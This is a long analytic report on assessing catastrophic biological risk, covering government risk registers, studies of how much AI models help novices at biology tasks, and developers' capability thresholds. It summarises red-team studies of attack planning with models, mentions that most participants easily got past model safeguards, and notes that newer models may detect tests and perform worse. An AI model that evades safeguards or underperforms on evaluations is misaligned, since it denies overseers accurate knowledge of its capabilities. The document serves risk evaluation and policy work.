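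The material threat determination is the instrument that most directly affects spending. The Project BioShield Act of 2004, which Congress passed after the anthrax letters, created it. Hardly anyone except a government would buy a treatment for smallpox or inhaled anthrax, so drug companies had little reason to develop one. The Act set up a guaranteed market, initially worth $5.6 billion over ten years.

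DHS assesses current and emerging CBRN agents and determines which pose a material threat to the American population "sufficient to affect national security". The health department then considers how exposure to each of these agents would affect public health and whether the country needs a medical countermeasure, such as a vaccine or a drug. If it does, the government can commit to buying a suitable product for the national stockpile, even before regulators have approved it.

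A determination therefore classifies an agent, which either has one or doesn't. It includes no estimate of how many people an attack would kill and no public probability. This suits purchasing decisions, because a vaccine works against a particular organism however many people an attacker exposes. But the approach is poorly suited to unknown pathogens, since nobody can order a vaccine against an unidentified organism.

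American medical planning has been moving beyond this list. PHEMCE (2026), the group of federal agencies that coordinates medical countermeasures, says its view of the threat once centred on known terrorist CBRN threats but now also includes accidents, other deliberate threats and a wider range of new natural pathogens. It puts the total need for 2025 to 2029 at $66.9 billion, or about $13.4 billion a year. It calculated this without considering competing priorities, so the figure is closer to a list of everything the agencies want than to a budget.

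RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) has the widest scope of these American documents. RAND wrote it for DHS and FEMA to meet a requirement of the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. It covers severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and AI. Drawing on existing evidence, it assesses each danger's likelihood, possible consequences, uncertainty and potential to change over the next decade. RAND expected the risk from pandemics to grow. It was much less certain about AI, and part of its concern was that AI could make other dangers worse, including pandemics. This is close to the British treatment of AI as a chronic risk that aggravates acute ones.

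### One attack in two systems

The attack in the previous section that killed 20,000 people in one city shows how much the two approaches differ. Suppose the disease does not spread from person to person.

On the British grid, the death toll is well above the threshold for the top impact level. The attack would count as a larger-scale CBRN attack, with a likelihood of 1% or less over two years. The choice of agent would not change the attack's position on the grid, though it would matter to the officials who wrote the scenario and the doctors who treated the victims.

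In the United States, medical preparation for a biological attack depends heavily on the agent used, even when the death toll could be the same. Anthrax has had a material threat determination for about two decades, and the government has already bought medicines for it. BioShield would have bought nothing specifically for an organism without a determination.

If a natural outbreak killed 20,000 people in the same city, Britain would place it outside the terrorism chapter and assess it over five years, but would still score its impact as catastrophic. The US biodefence strategies would cover it because they apply whatever the origin, but BioShield might not. Congress funds preparations for pandemic influenza separately.

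The grid shows a British planner that the attack is less likely than a pandemic, but not whether the country has the right drug. An American official can look up whether the stockpile has a drug for a listed agent, but the public documents do not compare that agent with a flood or a pandemic. The British government partly makes up for the gap in its grid by planning for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or contaminated buildings. It maintains stockpiles and expert teams that it can use whatever the cause.

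### Known enemies or possible capabilities

These schemes also reflect an older dispute in defence planning. Threat-based planners start with known enemies and assess their intentions, weapons and likely actions. Capability-based planners start with what an attacker could do, whoever it is. The Pentagon adopted the second approach in its 2001 defence review, which focused more on how an adversary might fight than on who it might be.

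ODNI's assessment takes the first approach, describing the job of intelligence as early warning of changes in "adversary intent and capabilities". The British likelihood scores also require some evidence of intent. PHEMCE's move towards new pathogens of any origin is closer to the second approach.

The case for starting with known enemies is that it ties spending to evidence, and biological attacks have been rare. In October 2025, the biological weapons analysts Cross and Carus doubted that a biological arms race was near. Participants in a March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, likewise reported a clearer sense of the risk than of any existing threat. A government that prepares for everything that is biologically possible has no obvious place to stop, and the cost rises quickly, as PHEMCE's $66.9 billion figure shows. It may also alarm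 other countries, because research into defences against an imagined weapon can look like research into the weapon itself.

The main weakness of this approach is that governments have been bad at identifying enemies, as the Soviet programme and Aum both showed. Few people listing likely biological attackers in 1989 would have included a Japanese religious group. When intelligence agencies report no known threat, a reader cannot tell from the report whether there is no threat or the agencies have missed one.

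A group's intentions can change within months, but developing a new vaccine and building the factories to make it usually takes years. A government that waits for evidence of intent before it starts on a countermeasure could easily be too late. This is a strong argument for developing medicines before such evidence appears, but a much weaker one for starting police investigations that early, because police cannot investigate everyone who might in theory be capable of an attack.

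Natural outbreaks and accidents involve no enemy, so a purely threat-based system would leave them to the health department. Robert Kadlec, a former US health official, concludes that governments should instead treat the spread of high-containment laboratories, and secretive research with links to a state, as a security problem. An annotated bibliography for the Livermore workshop by the Center for Global Security Research (2026) summarises his argument, which holds that COVID-19 began with a laboratory escape. That claim is disputed, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the accidents at Sverdlovsk and Beijing show that laboratories can be dangerous. The likely size of such an outbreak remains uncertain, and the "limited" score in the British register suggests that the government expects a small one.

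AI makes the choice between the two approaches more important. A new model can give the same ability to millions of people at once, before any of them has shown an interest in misusing it. Threat-based assessment might show no change until a particular group started to act. Capability-based assessment would pick up the change as soon as tests revealed it, but could not show whether anyone would use the ability. According to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026), the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, has said that AI is "supercharging" risks that include the development of biological weapons. That statement is about capability, and on its own it is little evidence of how many people want such weapons.

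It seems sensible to use both approaches for different decisions. Evidence of intent is most useful for investigations and short-term warnings. Possible capability is a better guide to anything that takes years to build, such as vaccine factories, or that would help with natural disease anyway. The threat-based objection about cost is hardest to answer for expensive countermeasures against a single agent that no known enemy has and that is unlikely to arise naturally.

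### Where a grid misleads

A likelihood-impact grid is least reliable for risks that are rare, extreme and changing, as catastrophic biological events are. Officials can still use it to compare very different risks on one page, and outsiders can challenge the scores. Since 2025 the government has been able to update individual risks whenever the evidence changes. It also gives each score a confidence rating, and the detailed entries use lines to show the range of uncertainty.

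The most serious problem is that the top category on the impact scale has no upper limit. If 1% of the 35 million people who fell ill in the British pandemic scenario died, the toll would be about 350,000. That is 350 times the minimum for a catastrophic score, yet the pandemic would be in the same row as an attack that killed 1,001 people. Multiplying by likelihood makes the difference larger. An attack at the bottom of the row with a 1% chance has an expected toll of 10 deaths. The pandemic, even at a 5% chance, has an expected toll of 17,500, yet the two can be only two columns apart on the grid.

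The bottom of the likelihood scale has the same defect, because it puts a 1-in-600 chance and a 1-in-a-million chance in the same band, below 0.2%. The difference hardly matters for a small accident, but it matters enormously for an event that could kill a tenth of humanity. Such an event may not appear on the grid at all, because the reasonable worst case leaves out highly unlikely extremes. The method can therefore exclude events of the scale that some definitions of a GCBR require.

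Officials have a practical reason for leaving out the worst scenarios. A plan for the worst pandemic might be so expensive, or so hopeless, that nobody would carry it out. Hospitals and water companies can prepare for half the population falling ill, and some of those preparations would help in a worse event. This approach works only if a worse event needs more of the same preparations, rather than different ones such as plans to run essential services with very few staff.

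Using different time periods for attacks and natural hazards causes a smaller distortion. Suppose an attack and a natural outbreak each have a 0.4% chance of happening in any year. The attack has a chance of about 0.8% over two years, which puts it in the second-lowest band, while the outbreak has a chance of about 2% over five years, which puts it one band higher. Anyone comparing the two on the grid would conclude that the outbreak was more likely, although their annual chances are identical.

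To protect sensitive information, the government combines some security risks and plots the average of their scores. Because the scale is logarithmic, this can hide most of the harm from the larger attacks. On the 2025 scale, an attack that kills 100 people scores 3 for deaths, and one that kills 50,000 scores 5. Their average score is 4, the level for 201 to 1,000 deaths, but the average number of deaths is about 25,000. Dividing CBRN attacks into three sizes reduces the problem, but it remains within the largest group, where the mildest and worst scenarios could differ most.

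A grid also plots each risk separately, so it cannot show how one might worsen another. The House of Lords committee complains that British plans deal with one emergency at a time and neglect a "polycrisis", in which several happen together or set each other off. According to its report, Britain imports 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics from China, and its last domestic antibiotic factory closed in 2025. In a pandemic, many patients could need antibiotics for secondary infections just as China needed them too. If supplies were interrupted, the shortage and the pandemic would make each other worse.

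The width of the bands may be the greatest limitation for anyone trying to monitor AI. Suppose the chance of a large biological attack within two years is 0.3%, and AI triples it to 0.9%. Both figures are in the band from 0.2% to 1%, so the dot would stay in the same square. Officials could record the change in the classified assessment or in the text of the entry if they could measure it, but a public reader who relied on the grid would see no difference until the chance passed 1%.

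## Uplift: how much an AI system adds to what people can already do

The British register can reflect AI's effect on biological attacks only if officials can measure it. Researchers usually try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with existing tools such as the internet. Uplift studies mostly concern the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is one of the three terms in the risk formula.

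Uplift is the difference between what someone can do with an AI system and what they could do without it. A chatbot that explains basic microbiology gives no uplift to a microbiologist, and little to a student who could find the same explanation in a textbook. It may give a lot to someone who would not have known which textbook to use.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies that AI helps, which the evidence does not always support. A model that gives confident wrong answers could leave people worse off than a search engine would.

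### Fixing the comparison

To measure uplift, researchers must first decide who the user is, what the user is trying to do, and which tools the comparison group may use. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) say in an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, that earlier studies made these choices differently, so their results are hard to compare.

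Uplift depends on what the user already knows. Gupta and colleagues recruited biology participants who had passed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but had not finished a degree in one. Their results may not apply to a complete beginner, who might not understand the model's answers, or to a professional, who might make better use of them. Uplift also depends on the task, because AI might help someone answer a question or write a plan without helping them carry out an experiment.

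The comparison group usually has internet access but no AI. This is harder to arrange than it used to be, because researchers now have to block the AI-written answers in search engines. The standard is also debatable. If the comparison group had last year's AI models, a new model might add almost nothing. Every developer could then truthfully report that its latest release made little difference, even if all the releases together had made a large one. A government tracking changes in the risk needs the comparison with the internet alone, though a developer deciding whether to release one more model may reasonably care about the comparison with earlier models too.

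Researchers also need to decide in advance how large a difference counts. Gupta and colleagues call uplift "material" only if it is statistically significant and amounts to at least 10% of the scale on which experts score the work. It must also appear both when people plan from scratch and when they improve an existing plan. Requiring both guards against false alarms, but a model that helps with only one could still be useful to some attackers.

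### Tests of knowledge

The evidence that is easiest to gather comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that researchers put to a model. The best known in this field, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), asks about practical problems in virology experiments. Each question comes with a list of statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. There is no partial credit, so even specialists get low scores. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that experts averaged 22.2%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI and their colleagues.

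In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. Until about then, companies could cite benchmarks on which their models did worse than experts as evidence that the models were not dangerous. A low score is still fairly good evidence that a model isn't dangerous, because a model that doesn't know the answers is unlikely to be much help, but a high score doesn't settle whether it is.

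The main reason is that a benchmark has no user and no comparison group. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. Someone working in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter, describe them to the model, and then judge whether the answer makes sense.

### Tests of planning

Two red-team studies from January 2024, in which people played the part of attackers to expose weaknesses, shaped the early debate. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta and colleagues report that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 64% of the time. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants. Chan and colleagues describe the result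 as at most a mild improvement in accuracy, and it was not statistically significant.

Neither result rules out an effect from AI. With only 15 teams, ordinary differences in ability between teams could hide a considerable effect. Both studies are also now mainly of historical interest, since the models RAND tested dated from the summer of 2023.

The Amazon study was much larger. It tested a model before its release, using plans from 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, 139 of them in biology. The experts who scored the plans did not know which ones had involved AI. They rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans, yet those plans were not materially better than the ones people wrote with a search engine. So a model can give expert-level instruction without material uplift. The same method did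 find material uplift for radiological weapons, so it can evidently detect a difference, which makes the negative result in biology more informative.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial with a 2026 model. The trial involved no laboratory work and found no statistically significant uplift.

Nobody carried out these plans, so experts had to judge whether each would work. They could have overrated a polished plan that contained a single fatal error, or underrated a crude one whose mistakes a determined person could correct along the way.

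### Trials at a computer

Researchers can avoid relying on such judgements by setting problems with known answers. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several AI models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while the others had only the internet.

AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing:

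odds ratio = (odds of success with AI) / (odds of success without AI)

The probability of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 3.4, or 12 percentage points. These figures all correctly describe the same result, but people are most likely to quote the largest number. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

On the VCT, novices with little or no experience of complex biology experiments scored 27.7% with AI, compared with 5.1% for those with the internet alone. This was slightly better than the experts, who scored 22.2% without AI and under a short time limit. AI therefore gave novices real uplift, at least in answering questions.

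In many of the tests, though, the AI models did better alone than when a novice was using them. Participants often failed to obtain or recognise a good answer that was available. They were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it, so somebody who acted on such answers in a laboratory would often be wrong even with AI.

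AI did not help on one long task, where novices with AI scored 53.4% and those without it scored 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper the task was based on, and they suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is uncertain. Still, it suggests that measured uplift can depend heavily on what the comparison group already has. If much of a model's value lies in finding the right source, the model adds little when people already have that source.

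The study has some weaknesses. Researchers randomly assigned only the 47 participants who did the long computing tasks. Ten others answered the shorter questions, including the VCT, and alternated between working with and without AI. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. About 90% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. That is worrying, but it is weaker evidence than a direct test of the safeguards.

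### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has run the largest public trial in a real laboratory. It recruited 153 people, none of whom had more than two weeks' practical experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier public studies of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

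A random draw gave 77 of them access to the internet and to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals by those classifiers cannot explain the result. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the draw.

Participants then worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but they were told only the goal of each task and had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. The five tasks covered both basic skills, such as measuring small volumes of liquid and growing cells, and more difficult ones. Together, the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which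 group had produced them.

Before the participants started work, Active Site registered its main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759), and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, so the order of the two groups means very little.

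The smaller measures were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of those with the internet alone, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 90% of the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. People with AI also completed this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this as a positive trend.

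The trial turned out to be too small to answer its main question because far fewer people succeeded than Active Site or outside forecasters had expected. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

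### What the interval permits

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They did this analysis after seeing the main result, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

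In practice, a ratio like this depends heavily on how many people would have succeeded without AI.

| Success rate with the internet alone | At 0.74 times | At 1.42 times | At 2.62 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 7% | 13% |
| 20% | 15% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 37% | 71% | Impossible |

At the low end, AI would have reduced success by about a quarter, perhaps by sending people in the wrong direction. At the high end, it would have more than doubled success. An official could reasonably respond very differently to these two possibilities, and the trial does not show which is true. It does make a threefold or fivefold effect unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models on separate tasks like these. That is useful because high benchmark scores had led many people to expect a large effect. The last cell of the table shows that the ratio is also limited by how many people succeed without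 AI. When half of them do, AI can at most double the rate.

The figure cannot simply be multiplied over several tasks. The tasks are not really independent, since a careful and capable person is likely to do well at several of them, and AI helped with some more than with others. Multiplying 1.42 over three tasks would imply that AI made completing all three almost three times as likely (1.42³), but the same statistical model puts the ratio for the whole core sequence at only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

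The interval also covers only the uncertainty within this trial. It does not account for better models, users who have practised with AI for more than four hours, or people who have more than eight weeks.

### From high scores to a dangerous user

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Anyone who reasons from benchmark scores to that kind of danger needs roughly these premises:

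1. The best models know as much as experts about practical biology.
2. People without that expertise can get the knowledge out of a model and tell good answers from bad ones.
3. Better answers make them more likely to succeed in the laboratory.
4. Success at laboratory tasks would bring them close to being able to carry out an attack.

The claim about expert knowledge is strong for test questions but weaker for researchers' day-to-day decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records, asking them what experiment to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. They often interpreted earlier results well but then chose the wrong next step. One-sentence hints, which a novice would not know to give, improved their answers.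 This suggests that the agents had the knowledge but did not apply it unprompted.

This is a small test by a company, Gamow Labs, with one attempt per task, and a laboratory's own decision may not be the only good one. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, gives a related reason for caution about older benchmarks. Many use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images found in ordinary lab work.

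Zhang and colleagues provide the best support for the idea that novices can extract expert knowledge, since their participants did very well on the VCT. The laboratory trial supports it less strongly. Participants there got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but struggled with a task that required the model to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials, which the models often got wrong. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but their requests were no more likely to be correct.

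How much participants used the models did not predict whether they succeeded at growing cells. The models could have examined photographs of the cells for signs of trouble, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may need more skill in questioning AI than they picked up during the study. If so, the trial would underestimate what a more practised user could do.

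The last premise is the hardest to test, and the laboratory trial was not designed to test it. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, divided the work into separate tasks, and simplified some of them. Someone planning an attack would have to obtain the laboratory and materials, put the steps together, and avoid attracting attention. Aum Shinrikyo had trouble with more than one of these.

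### The objection from tacit knowledge

Sceptics argue that good answers may not lead to laboratory success, which depends on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that Aum lacked. Someone growing cells, for example, has to notice that the cells look unhealthy before asking a chatbot what is wrong.

The trial offers some support for this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Working scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which finds that researchers use AI a great deal but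 get less help from it in the laboratory.

Peppin and colleagues (2024) make a broader objection in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review of research on language models and biological design tools. They found the studies immature, often speculative and limited in their methods, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Their criticism of the methods was fair, because much of the alarm then rested on benchmarks and demonstrations without a comparison group. In the larger and better trials run since, results from laboratory work have been closer to what sceptics expected than results from tasks done at a computer.

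However, one finding from Active Site counts against the tacit knowledge argument. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it using only the internet. Some tacit knowledge is evidently easier to acquire than experts assume, given eight weeks, a good laboratory and unlimited attempts. The barrier is therefore lower for everyone, with or without AI, and AI has less to add.

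A later analysis suggests that bad advice caused some of the failures that had been attributed to lack of manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on a task that began with a purely intellectual step, choosing the right components from a list and a suitable way to combine them. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the correct components but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded at the task, which made it look as though most had failed in the lab work.

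The notebooks, however, showed that many participants had requested the correct components along with several wrong ones, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people chose both the right components and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%. The other 17 failed despite these correct choices, so tacit knowledge could still matter a lot. The 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, in which case 41% would overstate how well a typical novice would do with correct advice.

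### Newer models and more skilled users

One reply to the sceptics is that the models have improved since the summer of 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly written questions. A novice with a current model would therefore probably get further with the task they examined. How much further is unclear, because the new analysis included no new laboratory work. Correct advice would help most with the steps where wrong advice had held participants back, and less with practical problems such as repeated contamination of cells.

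No group appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. AI development outpaces such trials, and developers launched four new frontier models while Active Site's was running. Luca Righetti, one of that trial's senior authors, proposes in a piece for METR running them regularly, perhaps twice a year, to check whether benchmark results still correspond to what people can do. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for developing the VCT, but he thinks finding capable staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Trials every six months would still report on models that were no longer the latest, but they would be more useful than relying on the 2025 result indefinitely, particularly now that Active Site's trial has established how often novices succeed without AI.

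The other reply is that novices may be the wrong people to study. Someone with a few years of training can ask better questions, can notice a bad answer, and already has some of the manual skill that a chatbot can't provide. Suppose AI doubles a novice's chance of success at a difficult project from 1% to 2%, and raises a trained person's from 30% to 45%. The novice has the larger ratio, at 2 against 1.5, but the trained person gains 15 percentage points and the novice gains one. Reporting only ratios would direct attention to the wrong group. The total effect would also depend on how many people in each group wanted to attempt the project, and there are far more novices than trained biologists.

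There is little evidence that trained people gain more from AI than beginners do. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts' accuracy improved by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience of biology changed how much AI helped with growing cells. However, everyone in their trial was close to a beginner, so it was a weak test of whether substantial training makes a difference.

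Righetti expects studies of expert teams to be much harder than the one he worked on. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is difficult to define when the work is too new to have an established procedure for comparison. Researchers would also need stricter oversight, because a realistic test of whether AI helps experts do dangerous research could itself produce dangerous results.

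## Capability thresholds and how developers decide that one is crossed

An uplift trial takes months, and its result may be consistent with anything from a small hindrance to a large benefit. A company with a finished model still has to decide whether to release it, and with what protections. The leading developers have tried to make part of that decision in advance by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic describes the principle as "if-then". For instance, if a model exceeds a certain level of ability in biological science that could help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company should introduce stricter safeguards.

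### The parts of a threshold

A capability threshold has four parts: a user, a task, a size of effect and a safeguard. In CB-1, Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, the user is a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The task is to make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The effect is that the model can "significantly help" the user do this.

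Anthropic calls its safeguards for CB-1 the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. They include classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, with exemptions for trusted users. The company also pays outsiders to find ways past the classifiers and uses security controls to make the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, harder to steal.

The vaguest part of the threshold is how large the effect must be. The Amazon study counted uplift as material only if it reached 10% of the scoring scale, but Anthropic gives no number for "significantly", so two careful assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed CB-1.

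A risk threshold limits the probability or size of harm. For example, a company might refuse to release any model that would cause more than one expected death a year. It would have to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how many would get past its safeguards, and how much damage they would do, whereas a capability threshold only requires it to know what the model can do.

Capability and risk can diverge, as in Anthropic's main release of June 2026, which offered one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had additional safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted, but only a small number of trusted partners could use it. Because the underlying model was the same, both configurations fell on the same side of any capability threshold. Their risks could be quite different, and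 it isn't obvious which was riskier, because Mythos 5 would be more dangerous in the wrong hands but far fewer people could use it.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express this as a simple formula:

added harm under a form of release = exposure × added harm under public access

Exposure is 1 when anyone can use the model through the company's service. It is lower when the company vets its users, and it can be higher than 1 when the company publishes the weights, because people can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. If vetting cut exposure to 0.1, the expected harm would fall by 90%. Nobody has measured exposure well, though. Anterola and colleagues use illustrative guesses in their calculations, which concern cyber attacks.

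Governments have also set thresholds for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes compute as the common initial metric for identifying models that need closer examination. Both the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI and the EU's AI Act used it. A developer can calculate training compute without testing the model, but it is a crude guide to biological risk. A small design tool trained on genetic data might need far less compute than a chatbot and still be more useful to an expert.

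Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and cite Koessler and colleagues' argument that companies should define their thresholds primarily in terms of risk. For rare or novel catastrophes, however, risk estimates depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. A capability threshold avoids some of these assumptions, but choosing the level still requires a judgement about risk.

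### How the companies' levels compare

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two biological thresholds. Google DeepMind, which calls its thresholds critical capability levels, has one that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The table summarises the OpenAI wording of April 2025 and the Google DeepMind wording of September 2025, as Anterola and colleagues quote them, and the Anthropic policy that took effect on 8 July 2026.

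| Level | User | Task | Effect | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon with serious catastrophic potential | Significant help | Not stated |
| OpenAI High | Novices | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Meaningful assistance that enables them to do it | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | The company's reference scenarios | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Not stated |
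| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Develop and deploy a novel weapon | Substitutes for a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle | Enables the expert, or does the work without human intervention | Not stated |

The first three levels nearly match. All concern help for people with modest skills or resources, and Anthropic and OpenAI both focus on known weapons. Anterola and colleagues think this similarity makes a common minimum standard easier to achieve for these levels than for the higher ones. They also warn that the companies agree only on wording, not on how to measure anything.

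Google DeepMind's level is partly a risk threshold. Testing a model cannot measure how much expected harm it adds, because that also depends on how many people would attempt an attack. A model could reach OpenAI's High level by enabling novices to create a known threat, yet stay below Google DeepMind's level if that company believed hardly any novices would try. Anterola and colleagues make the same point about the two companies' thresholds for cyber attacks.

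The choice of baseline matters because comparing models with last year's can hide a large cumulative change. OpenAI avoids this for its High threshold by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic's 2023 baseline for CB-2 largely does the same. The wording of CB-1 does not specify a baseline.

The higher levels are harder to compare. Google DeepMind has not published one, and OpenAI has not shown in its published evaluations how it would test for Critical. Read literally, OpenAI's Critical level also looks easier to reach in one respect than Anthropic's CB-2. A model that enabled an ordinary expert to develop a dangerous new agent would qualify as Critical. To reach CB-2, it would have to let a team do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists worldwide. Anthropic envisions a team with millions of dollars and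 support from people with recent doctorates from top universities.

CB-2 also sets a minimum level of harm. A footnote defines "catastrophic harm" as consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, whereas the older wording required far greater damage. Anthropic has therefore lowered the minimum harm but raised the contribution a model must make, from significantly helping a team to replacing a scarce specialist.

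### Why no test result settles the matter

Anterola and colleagues looked for a biological test that all the companies could use as a shared trigger. The test would have to leave room for higher scores, be accepted by more than one company, and cover the whole course of an attack. They found none that met all three conditions. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test can still rise, and several companies use it, but it covers only one kind of knowledge. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole course of an attack, but no other company runs them and outsiders cannot repeat them.

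It is easier to test whether a model has crossed a threshold for cyber attacks than for biological weapons. Researchers can test a model on a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps, and count how often it completes all of them. Anterola and colleagues propose that any complete run should trigger stronger safeguards. Biology has no safe equivalent, because a complete test would mean making a weapon.

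Anthropic's trials show that a single score is a poor basis for deciding whether a threshold has been crossed. The company measured how much better people's written plans were with a model than without it, and had set a twofold improvement in advance as a warning signal. According to Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97. Experts then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, to be slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and it made more critical errors. The samples were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. Newer models may also sometimes detect that they are being tested and perform worse as a result. Even if the scores were reliable, 2.03 would mean almost the same as 1.97.

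The thresholds themselves are ambiguous, and better measurement would not change that. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passed CB-1. It also said that the wording of CB-2 at the time, read literally, would already cover "many models", because many gave significant help to people working on novel weapons. Anthropic thought this reading was too literal and did not match the risks it was concerned about, and said it would probably revise the text.

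In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying evaluations in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between a tested model and the threshold, because the science was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. That poses a problem for Raman and colleagues, who recommend adequate safety margins precisely because the estimates are uncertain.

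The July 2026 policy goes further in the same direction. Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and that developers should instead make a strong argument for safety. It acknowledges the drawback that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

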